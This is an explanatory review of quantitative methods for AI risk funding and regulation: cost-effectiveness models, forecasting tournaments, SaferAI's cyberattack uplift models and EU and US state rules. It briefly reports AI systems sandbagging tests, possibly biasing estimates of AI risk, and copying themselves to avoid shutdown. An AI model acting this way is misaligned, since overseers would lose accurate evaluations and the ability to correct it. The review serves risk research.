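The AI half of the model adapts earlier work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project and by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. It assumes that 500 people will be working on AI safety when dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would avert another 3% of the possible catastrophes. Each additional researcher therefore averts 0.006% on average. Because returns diminish, the first to join averts about 1.4 times that average. Recruits also draw others into the field, so one recruit today eventually results in 2.3 researchers. With both adjustments, one recruit today averts about 0.019% of the possible catastrophes.

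The model's inputs imply roughly a 5.4% chance of an AI catastrophe, so one recruit lowers the risk by about 0.001 percentage points. At $6 million per career, a 0.01-percentage-point reduction costs about $57 million, or $131 million including pay for the extra people whom the recruit attracts.

The 3% is the least certain step. The model's range for it is 0.1% to 10%, and the table shows how the price varies across that range. The third column is based on the 9 billion lives that the paper assumes an AI catastrophe would end. The last column is based on the estimate of ten quadrillion future people that Cremer and Kemp cite.

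| Doubling the work averts | Cost of 0.01 points | Cost per life, 9 billion people | Cost per million lives, ten quadrillion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.7 billion | $1,900 | $1,700 |
| 3% | $57 million | $63 | $57 |
| 10% | $17 million | $19 | $17 |

Denkenberger and colleagues cite a cost of $900 to $7,000 per life saved for the best global health charities. A donor who cares only about people alive today and doubts that more AI safety work would help much should regard the two causes as roughly equal. A donor who counts the ten quadrillion future lives will prefer AI safety under every estimate in the table. That donor would prefer it even if doubling the work averted a millionth as much risk, so the choice depends on the moral assumption rather than on evidence about AI safety research.

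AI safety and food research both protect the future, so valuing the future highly does not help in choosing between them. With the averages from Sandberg's version, $40 million of food research saves about half a percentage point of humanity's potential, or 0.01 points for about $0.8 million. The AI figure is 75 times higher. Nearly all of the difference comes from assuming that $40 million would prevent 20% of the loss from a nuclear war, while doubling a $3 billion field would prevent only 3% of AI catastrophes. If the food research prevented 0.3% of the loss, the two would cost about the same for the same benefit. The full simulation puts the ratio at 10 instead of 75, partly because it averages the results over uncertain inputs instead of using average inputs. For example, if the AI field might have only 90 researchers, each recruit is worth much more on average.

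### Tools for comparing causes

The team first built its model in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet in which cells can hold ranges. Ozzie Gooen, who created Guesstimate, later founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which developed a small programming language called Squiggle for the same purpose. In Squiggle, "0.001 to 0.1" means a log-normal distribution with 5% of its probability below the first number and 5% above the second.

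In that notation, the range from 0.1% to 10% has a median of 1% but an average of 2.7%, because the high values pull the average up. A funder who used the median in the calculation above would value AI safety research at little more than a third as much as one who used the average.

In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises donors, released a cross-cause model that compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. For a project to reduce existential risk, the user sets the chance that it has any effect, the chance that it makes matters worse, and how far into the future the benefits count. The program then simulates the project many times and reports the result in the same unit of health it uses for the other causes. In most runs a typical risk project achieves nothing, and a few runs produce almost all of the value. Donors who dislike gambling on small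 chances can therefore reject a project that others rank first, even if they accept every input.

No funder has publicly said that Squiggle or the cross-cause model changed a particular existential risk grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, comes closer to using numbers to set its grants. Its advisers draw a curve for each applicant showing how much good they expect each additional dollar to do, and a computer program uses the curves to divide the money. The curves record the advisers' judgment and need not be based on a model of the world.

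### How fast to spend

A foundation that intends to give away a fixed fortune should make a grant today only if it does more good than the least valuable grant it would otherwise make later. Open Philanthropy called this comparison its "last dollar" analysis. In a 2021 interview, Cotra roughly estimated that the last dollar spent on existential risk would reduce it at a cost of $200 trillion per world saved. That is $20 billion for a 0.01-percentage-point reduction, 350 times the AI figure above. The two estimates need not conflict, since the last dollar is spent after the best projects have been funded. But almost any serious proposal would be more cost-effective than Cotra's estimate, so it could do little to separate good grants from mediocre ones.

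The organisation's announcements show how it applied this idea. In 2022 it cut its planned giving to the global health charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from $500 million to $350 million. Its assets had lost value, so the money would run out sooner and the last dollar would go to a better opportunity. That November, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had removed another large funder, it paused most new commitments aimed at the long-term future. Karnofsky explained in early 2023 that staff had set the new standard by sorting past grants into tiers according to their judgment of value for money, then choosing a cut-off that would spend the fund over a few decades. This followed the reasoning of the last-dollar approach, but the rankings relied on staff judgment rather than an estimate of dollars per world.

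Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a full spending schedule for the Center on Long-Term Risk in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In their model, money buys research and influence over AI development, with diminishing returns to both. A funder who spends too quickly wastes money on poor projects and loses investment income, while one who waits too long has unspent money when AGI arrives. The model also allows for a "fire alarm", a clear warning shortly before AGI, after which the funder spends as much as possible.

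Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated the existing rate at 3% or less. The best schedule usually did 5% to 15% better than spending only the interest, a small gain compared with the hundredfold uncertainty about what the money achieves. An earlier model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, also found that donors should spend faster if AGI is near, although donors in that model could change their spending only once a decade.

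One reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought its 2% annual allowance for other catastrophes was far too high. The model put the heaviest spending after the most likely date for AGI, and the reader wondered whether this counted against it. Such a schedule can make sense if the funder's capital grows faster than the chance of AGI falls, but few funders would plan that way.

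Cook later used the model to estimate the value of better forecasts. A funder who switched from near certainty of a medium wait for AGI to near certainty of a short one would gain 40% by changing its spending schedule to match. Small changes in confidence made little difference. A funder who gave some weight to both Cotra's 2020 dates and earlier ones would therefore have lost little through bad timing, while one who ruled out early dates might have lost a good deal. No funder has publicly said that the model changed its rate of spending.

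### Trying to narrow the disagreement

All of these calculations depend on an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and informed people's estimates differ widely. In 2022 the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute tested whether argument would narrow these differences. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four months of forecasting by 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who earned rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

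Experts and superforecasters remained far apart in their estimates. Longterm Wiki gives the median estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 as 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters. The two groups differed most on AI. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was about 3% among AI experts and 0.4% among superforecasters.

The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. After weeks of reading and discussion, neither side had moved much toward the other. Together they looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves and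 avoid shutdown. The participants expected even that answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

Sceptics and worried participants agreed more about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reported that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The median sceptic put the probability of severe harm from AI over that period at 30%, and the median worried participant put it at 40%. Severe harm included extinction and large falls in population or well-being. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon the harm would come, which affects when a funder should spend. A funder who expects the danger in 300 years has good reason to invest the money and spend it later.

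In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find better forecasting questions by asking 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and what they would think the chance of extinction was if the event did or did not happen.

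The ranking rewards questions that are likely to change a belief. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 1%. An event with a 10% chance of happening would raise that to 5.5%, and its absence would lower it to 0.5%, so the expected change is 0.9 percentage points. Another event would raise the estimate to 50% but has only a 0.2% chance of happening. Its expected change is 0.2 points, which makes the more dramatic question the less useful one. (The study's own measure is more elaborate but follows the same idea.)

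Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The best of these concerned AI systems restricting people's lives on a large scale, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens out of a national election. The highest-rated question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths that meet with an ineffectual response, was due by 2050. The factor of nine is rough because it is based on eight forecasters. The method was expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend it only for important topics with large research budgets. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the questions to the public.

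The study's "value of information" measure tracks changes in belief, whereas in decision analysis the term refers to changes in choice. Open Philanthropy paid for the study but has not published a list of grants that depend on the answers.

### How the short-term forecasts scored

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that events had settled by 2025. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Across questions on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 25% and superforecasters 10%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

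Both groups, however, overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts.

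The experts' lead on AI rests on four results that all reflect how fast AI improved over the same three years, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The institute found no significant link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, so a funder can't use these scores to choose between 3% and 0.4% for a cost-effectiveness model. Taking the median of many forecasts has better support, at least for short-term questions.

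### The case against relying on the estimates

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, an essay by a former top-ranked player on the prediction site Manifold, argues that forecasting has not proved very useful and receives tens of millions of dollars a year because it has become part of a subculture. A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program*, the announcement of the funder's forecasting grants, called the platforms Open Philanthropy had supported "underwhelming" for the money, judging by what outsiders could see.

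The institute answers that AI companies and government agencies have used its work in decisions it cannot disclose. Its one public example is Open Philanthropy's invitation for proposals for better AI benchmarks, which cites the institute's tournament. Tournament participants expected AI systems to master most existing benchmarks within a few years, but did not think that progress on them would settle the argument about risk. The institute says this finding helped persuade Open Philanthropy to issue the invitation. This is the best-documented effect on grants of any work in this group, and it came from a finding about what forecasters disagreed on, not from a probability of extinction.

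An older, statistical objection comes from Karnofsky, who argued in 2011, while at GiveWell, that donors should not take a very high estimate literally when the evidence behind it is weak. Suppose a funder believes that two serious causes usually differ in value by a factor of about three, and that models like the one for resilient foods are typically wrong by a factor of ten. If the model then estimates that one cause is 400 times better, Bayes' rule reduces the funder's best estimate to about three times better. If such models were typically wrong by only a factor of three, the best estimate would be about 20 times better. The funder should still favor the same cause in both cases, but with much less urgency.

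Defenders of the models reply that a funder who ignores them still relies on assumptions but leaves them unstated. Given the averages in Sandberg's version, anyone who prefers AI safety to food research must think that $40 million would prevent less than 0.3% of the long-term harm from a nuclear war, or that some other input is wrong by a similar factor. Stating which of these they believe lets other people check it, as happened when readers questioned the rate of algorithmic progress that Cotra assumed.

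This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but a weaker one for letting their product decide a grant. A funder can distrust the calculation without having an unstated opinion about each input, and explicit inputs can be partisan too, as the survey of eight researchers shows. The resilient foods model is most useful to a funder who ignores the 98% and asks what evidence there is that $40 million of research would prevent a fifth of the damage. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest improving the cost estimates through pilot projects and planning exercises, which would cost far less than the full programme.

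## Risk models of AI misuse and loss of control, 2025 to 2026

The philanthropic models needed only one number for the chance of an AI catastrophe. Each time AI companies finish a new system, they face the narrower question of how much more harm people could do with it than without it. Rules in the European Union and California now call on large developers to assess such risks but largely let them choose the method.

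Most AI companies' safety policies set limits on what a system can do without estimating the harm that might follow. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the limits that developers had published for cyberattacks. Microsoft's refers to "meaningful uplift", the extra ability that AI gives an attacker. Magic, a smaller developer, sets its limit at a tenfold or greater fall in an expert attacker's costs, but gives no probability of harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives US aviation rules as an example of a limit on the risk itself. Under those rules, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

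### From attackers to annual losses

Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI set out a six-step method for estimating the risk from AI in similar terms. They begin by choosing scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. Their example lists produce 560 combinations. They drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favour those that were common in the past or where they expect AI to help most.

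They then break each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from a success. They first estimate these quantities for a world without AI. Then they choose tests of AI ability that seem relevant to each quantity, estimate how the quantities would change as test scores rose, and combine the results into a total. The table uses invented figures.

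| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts by each attacker in a year | 2 | 2.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Harm from each success | $4 million | $4 million |
| Expected harm in a year | $20 million | $48 million |

AI multiplies the expected loss by 2.4, the product of 1.2 for more attackers, 1.25 for more attempts and 1.6 for a higher success rate. Safeguards that kept the success rate at 5% would cut the loss from $48 million to $30 million. Safeguards that only kept out the ten new attackers would cut it to $40 million.

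The modellers usually divide the success rate further. If an attack needs three steps with success rates of 50%, 40% and 25%, it succeeds 5% of the time overall. Raising the last figure to 40% produces the 8% in the table, so defenders would know which step to reinforce. However, a chain of narrow steps leaves out routes that nobody has listed, which someone estimating the success rate of a whole attack can allow for.

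The estimates for a world without AI come mainly from incident reports, industry and police figures, and case studies. A specialist reviews each model. To test the review, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one specialist, along with their reasons, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and planted errors may be easier to spot than unintentional ones.

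### Turning test scores into probabilities

Nobody has good data on how much a given AI system raises the success rate of real attacks, so the modellers use benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) as indirect evidence. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), uses two. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

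The team ranked the tasks by difficulty. They asked specialists to imagine an AI system that could reliably solve a given task and all easier ones, but would usually fail at harder ones. The specialists were then asked to estimate how likely criminals with full access to that system would be to succeed at a particular step.

Suppose an expert answers 25% for no AI, and 27%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% for five tasks of increasing difficulty. If a new system can solve the first three tasks, the model uses 40%. When a later system solves the fourth, the modellers can raise the figure to 50% without consulting the expert again.

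This works only if performance on the benchmark task is informative about the crime. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although several of the scenarios depend on it. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion on LessWrong, one of the modellers said that using only two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of the approach. Some experts had complained that the task they saw was irrelevant to the step they had to estimate. The team was adding other evidence, including more realistic tests on simulated networks.

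The procedure also takes a lot of expert time. For one scenario, each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of difficulty, discuss the results and then make the estimates again. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The team therefore used human estimates of AI's effects for only one of its nine scenarios and used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight.

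The researchers had the language model answer as five invented cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. As each expert, it analysed what solving the task would imply, made a first estimate, assessed how confident it should be, and gave a final answer. One human specialist then checked the results for implausible values.

### What simulation adds

The table above uses a single value for each quantity, but the experts give ranges. Murray and colleagues fit a curve to each range and combine the curves by Monte Carlo simulation. For quantities such as money, the average of the curve is

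(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If an attack most likely causes $4 million in harm but could cause anywhere from $1 million to $25 million, the average harm is $7 million. People asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value rather than the average. Multiplying best guesses would put the expected yearly loss without AI at $20 million instead of $35 million.

Simulation also shows how far the total could be from its average. Suppose the 150 yearly attempts with AI have a success rate of either 4% or 12%, and each success costs either $1 million or $7 million, with even odds for each pair. The average loss is still $48 million, but the four combinations give $6 million, $18 million, $42 million and $126 million. A regulator with a limit of $100 million would learn that the expected loss has a one in four chance of exceeding it.

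That is different from a one in four chance that losses will exceed $100 million in a given year. An attack that happens once a century and costs $10 billion adds $100 million to the expected yearly loss, but the loss in any one year is either nothing or $10 billion. The experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about averages, so Murray and colleagues think the method probably understates the risk of extreme losses, and they recommend modelling those separately. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models one possible source of such losses, self-spreading programs like WannaCry and NotPetya that destroy data. None of SaferAI's nine scenarios is built around such a program.

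Each run of the simulation takes all its values from a single expert. This avoids a fault of the MTAIR project's 2023 model, which combined different reviewers' answers at random.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The estimated loss rose in seven scenarios with the best AI systems of October 2025. Estimated losses were higher still with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase with the 2025 systems, but Murray and colleagues otherwise found no clear relationship between attackers' skill and how much AI helped them.

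Depending on the scenario, AI increased risk mainly by raising the success rate of attacks, the number of attackers, or the harm from each successful attack. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, because in the language model's estimates, limited infrastructure and fear of the police held attackers back. If this mix of factors is right, a test that measures only whether AI makes an attack more likely to succeed will miss much of the added risk.

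The estimated loss fell in two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's explanation was that AI tools might hinder or mislead skilled attackers, which is possible. But the team also found that the model handled uncertainty badly, tending to replace the original ranges, which were often wide and lopsided, with narrow, symmetrical ones. For example, suppose the most likely harm without AI is $4 million, with the range of $1 million to $25 million used above, and the model puts the most likely harm with AI at $5 million, with a range of $3 million to $7 million. The average harm then falls from $7 million to $5 million, even though the most likely harm has risen.

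The team could compare human experts' estimates with the language model's on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the language model's figures for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the harm were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the figures compounds these differences, so if all three were 70% lower, the total would be 97% lower. In the full simulation, the human experts' estimates produced a much larger increase in risk than the language model's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

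The human answers are also a doubtful standard. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it, apparently because they had overlooked the original figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Some experts whose answers were far from the group's average gave suitably wide ranges, but others whose answers were just as far from it seemed quite sure of them.

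Murray and colleagues suggest using their models to compare risks and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The comparisons also need care, because the flaw in the language model's ranges distorted some scenarios more than others. The study also assumes that attackers can bypass an AI company's safeguards and that defenders do not improve theirs. Both assumptions raise the estimates.

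Entirely new attacks, by contrast, lead to underestimates. If nobody attempts a certain kind of attack today, the number of attackers without AI is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero. The modellers would have to guess the number of attackers with AI directly.

### Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

Jackson and colleagues, writing for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, use a Bayesian network to judge whether an AI system's risk exceeds a level society considers intolerable. They illustrate the approach with phishing but do not propose a definitive threshold. The network can include defences as well as attackers' abilities, and analysts can update it with new evidence from benchmarks, incidents and red teaming, in which people try to make a system behave dangerously.

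For example, a hypothetical regulator might accept at most a 10% chance that a new system causes over $1 billion of extra fraud in a year. The chance of that much fraud depends on how much the system helps fraudsters and on whether defences keep up.

| | Defences keep up | Defences fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| The system gives major help | 10% | 40% |
| The system gives little help | 1% | 5% |

Before any tests, the analysts estimate a 20% chance that the system would give major help with fraud and a 50% chance that defences would keep up. The risk is 7.4%, which is acceptable. Red teamers then report that the system is very useful for fraud. They would report this 80% of the time if the system gave major help and 20% of the time if it did not, so the chance of major help rises to 50% and the risk to 14%. The company could help banks and email providers improve their defences. If that raised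 the chance that defences keep up from 50% to 90%, the risk would fall to 7.2%, and the company could release the system.

The answer depends heavily on how accurate the red teaming is. If red teamers gave the same report half the time for systems that offer little help, the risk would rise only to 9.3% and the system would pass without new defences. The regulator would therefore need to know the red teamers' false alarm rate, which can be measured only by testing many systems whose real effects are already known.

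SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network, but mainly to multiply and add its estimates. Its network leaves out many of the connections between steps, so it can give the chance that a whole attack succeeds but not, for instance, how success at one step changes the odds at another. The Berkeley approach includes more of these connections, so it needs more probabilities. Because a Bayesian network cannot contain loops, it cannot directly represent fraudsters and defences adapting to each other.

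### Loss of control and biological attacks

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three colleagues took a broader approach in 2025, adapting the probabilistic risk assessment used by reactor engineers to AI. According to the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, assessors examine an AI system's features, including its capabilities, its specialist knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do. They trace paths forward from these features to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would make them possible. They also consider the damage a system could do by failing at its job.

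This search does not depend on a list of past attacks, so it can cover loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. SaferAI's researchers believe their method would also extend to loss of control, but they have not tested this. They would have no baseline figures for a world without AI and no attackers to count.

Wisakanto's team gives probabilities in broad bands instead of exact figures. For misuse, the calculation is

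P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it).

With invented values of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.1, the result is 0.0005, which might fall in a band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The bands discourage false precision, but they can also hide progress, because a safeguard that halved the chance of misuse would reduce the result to 0.00025 and leave the system in the same band. Murray and colleagues also think the search turns up a potentially overwhelming number of scenarios.

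| Question | SaferAI's scenarios | The Berkeley network | Wisakanto's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much might AI add to the cost of a familiar attack? | Designed for this | Only if analysts add costs | Only as a broad band |
| Which step should defenders reinforce? | Designed for this | Possible, with enough detail | Possible, but only roughly |
| Is the risk above a set limit? | Only for the scenarios included | Designed for this | Only if the limit is far away |
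| What kinds of harm might everyone have missed? | Little help | Little help | Designed for this |

All three approaches depend on tests of AI systems, which are least reliable where loss of control is a danger. Murray and colleagues warn that a system may do worse on a test than it could, because the testers did not try hard enough or the system deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Either problem would lower the estimates in every scenario at once. Suppose the expected loss is $48 million if the tests are right and $400 million if they are wrong, and there is a 10% chance that they are wrong. The overall expected loss is then about $83 million, and nearly half of it comes from the possibility that the tests are wrong. In that case, checking the tests would be worth more than refining any of the scenarios.

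Analysts have also tried to connect test results to the risk of biological attacks. Murray and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti, who estimated how hypothetical results would change the chance of a lone terrorist starting an epidemic. In one such result, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza.

The implications of such a result depend on the starting point. A rise of ten percentage points makes capable attackers 11 times as common if 1% of potential attackers had the ability before, but only 25% more common if 40% did. Neither figure measures how many people would try, or whether more would try once it became easier. No laboratory experiment can answer that question, and the Department of Homeland Security and its reviewers argued over a similar one in 2008.

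The lack of biological attacks in recent years puts only a loose upper limit on the risk. Twenty-five years without an attack rule out, at the 95% confidence level, only an average rate above about 12% a year. If AI raised the annual risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, nobody would see the difference in the historical record for centuries.

### Correlated inputs, changing opponents and missing scenarios

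The 22 experts at the workshop discussed problems that affect all of these models. One is that the inputs are related. An AI system that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others, but most modellers assume that there are no correlations. The number of pairs of inputs that might be correlated rises from ten in a model with five inputs to 45 in a model with ten. SaferAI's method accounts for some of the correlation by tying its estimates to the same test scores, but not for correlation due to factors the tests don't measure.

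Assuming independence can change a decision. In the simulation example above, the success rate and the harm varied independently, so the average loss was $48 million and there was a one in four chance that the expected loss was above $100 million. If they were always both high or both low, the average would rise to $66 million and the chance to one in two. However, experts would have to estimate any correlations added to the model, and their estimates might be too uncertain to improve it. Several participants preferred simpler models for this reason.

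Most of the models also describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, although attackers and defenders both adapt, sometimes within hours. The main objection to the 2006 bioterrorism assessment was that it did not account for such adaptation. Modellers could simulate the two sides responding to each other, but that would need many more inputs. Without such simulations, they have to revise their models often, and the participants worried that the field did not have the people or money to keep up. They suggested recording the evidence for each assumption, so that modellers would review an assumption when a new AI system or an unusual attack called it into question.

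A third difficulty is that no set of scenarios is complete. Workshop participants thought that many current estimates might be lower bounds, because the scenarios that analysts leave out can only add to the total. A lower bound based on sound estimates can show that a risk is above a limit, but a company that wants to show its system is safe enough to release needs an upper bound, which these models do not provide. The missing scenarios matter less to a defender who only wants to know which of several familiar attacks to prepare for first.

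The participants were also uneasy about using AI to estimate the risks of AI. In the cyber study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied most of the estimates, and its own Cybench score helped to define the best AI of the time, so it was judging the danger of a system about as capable as itself. Its estimates were generally lower than those of the human experts, but nobody can say which were more accurate without a correct answer to compare them with. There is no evidence that it deliberately biased its answers. A more capable system that recognised the purpose of the questions could do so more easily, and officials may distrust AI estimates of AI risk even if they are accurate.

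### Testing the models without a catastrophe

These AI risk models cannot be checked against past events in the way that insurers can check a flood model against decades of floods. The catastrophes they describe have not happened, and people build the models partly to prevent them. The workshop did not solve this problem, but Jackson and colleagues list several partial tests.

The easiest checks to run are on a model's internal behaviour. Analysts can run a sensitivity analysis and see whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the numbers. These checks show how much a model depends on doubtful inputs, but not whether its structure is right. A model that leaves out an important kind of attack may pass all of them.

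Analysts can also build several models on different assumptions and compare the results. Two models' estimates of the yearly loss may differ tenfold while both show the same one of three safeguards reducing it most, which may be all a defender needs to know. But such agreement is weaker evidence if the models rely on the same experts, benchmarks or language model. The same doubt applied to the scoring exercise that confirmed most of the 2006 bioterrorism priorities.

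Experiments provide better evidence. In an uplift study, researchers give some novices access to an AI system and others only ordinary tools, then compare how many in each group complete a task. This directly tests one input of a model. Suppose a model predicts that AI raises the success rate at a certain step from 25% to 40%, and the study finds the same increase. With 100 people in each group, the 95% interval for the increase would run from about 2 to 28 percentage points. With 20 in each group, it would run from about −14 to 44, so the result would be consistent with both the model's prediction and AI being no help.

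A study of novices cannot test most of the other inputs either. Researchers cannot recruit state-sponsored spies for a controlled trial, or use one to find out how many criminals will take up a new tool. A trial can also test only existing AI systems, whereas the main attraction of SaferAI's method is that it gives estimates for future ones.

SaferAI's researchers hope to publish predictions of such studies' results in advance, which would at least stop them from adjusting the model afterwards. They have also made one prediction about real crime. One of their models implies that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks in which it both locks a victim's files and threatens to publish them. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice.

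If AI reaches that level, criminals have access to it and the number of attacks per group stays flat, the prediction will have failed and the modellers should revise their estimates. An increase would be harder to interpret, because the number of attacks could rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with AI. Defences and criminals' habits are changing at the same time as AI systems, and at least one well-known ransomware group has already switched from locking files to mostly just stealing them.

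## What laboratories and governments relied on in decisions about frontier AI, 2025 to 2026

AI companies have had to decide which systems to train and release before anyone could validate these risk models. In 2025 and 2026 they publicly justified these decisions mostly with test results, expert judgement and past accidents. Over the same period the European Union, California and New York wrote rules on how large developers should assess catastrophic risks, but none of these rules requires a numerical probability.

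| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Binding | Binding from January 2027 |
| Risk modelling | Required, with the method left open | Not required by name | Not required by name |
| Probability of harm | Required, but words are enough | Not required | Not required |
| Thresholds | Based on capabilities, with risk estimates optional | Based on capabilities | Based on capabilities |

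### The European Code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the potential of the most capable models to cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties, though following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may comply in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026.

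A company that follows the Code identifies the risks from a model, writes scenarios for them and tests the model. Under Measure 3.3, it then carries out "systemic risk modelling" that builds on the scenarios and uses methods that are at least "state-of-the-art". Under Measure 3.4, it estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros, "unlikely" with "high" impact, or just the word "critical".

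Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not specify which methods are state of the art, and that experts have not agreed on any. A company could probably defend its use of a fault tree, a Bayesian network or a few pages of careful reasoning. If one method became standard, officials could argue that cruder ones no longer qualified, but under Measure 3.4 the company could still report its result in words.

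The Code bases the decision to proceed mainly on capabilities. For most risks, the company sets measurable tiers for what its AI model can do, and it may add risk estimates. It should proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must allow for weak tests and failed safeguards, and the Code suggests also considering the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Few models of catastrophe have a record that could be used for this.

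Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached, and these estimates could create such a record. Companies may give them as probability distributions. If companies make ten forecasts that each give a 70% chance of reaching the next tier within a year, about seven should come true. If all ten come true within six months, officials will have good reason to think that companies are underestimating the pace. The Commission's AI Office receives the unredacted frameworks, so it could run this check even if the public could not.

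Projections of training computation, though not of harm, have also influenced advice about which companies the rules should cover. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Training computation would grow that much in about 20 months at the fourfold yearly rate that Epoch AI measured.

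### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text, which the AI law archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets precise thresholds for the severity of a catastrophe. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The AI model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evaded human control. The law is much less precise about probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

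Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Jackson and colleagues see the two state laws as part of a shift toward measurable risk thresholds. Their description seems too generous, because only the size of the harm is measurable. Two developers could publish the same summary even if one put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and the other at 20%.

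The limit to single incidents also affects which estimates are relevant. Suppose an AI system leads to 40 extra ransomware attacks a year, each costing $30 million. The total is $1.2 billion, but no single attack comes near the legal definition. A second system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $2 billion attack. Its expected cost is only $2 million a year, yet it might pose a catastrophic risk under the law. SaferAI's models add up the yearly losses from many attacks, so even an accurate result from them would not show whether a system poses a catastrophic risk under California law.

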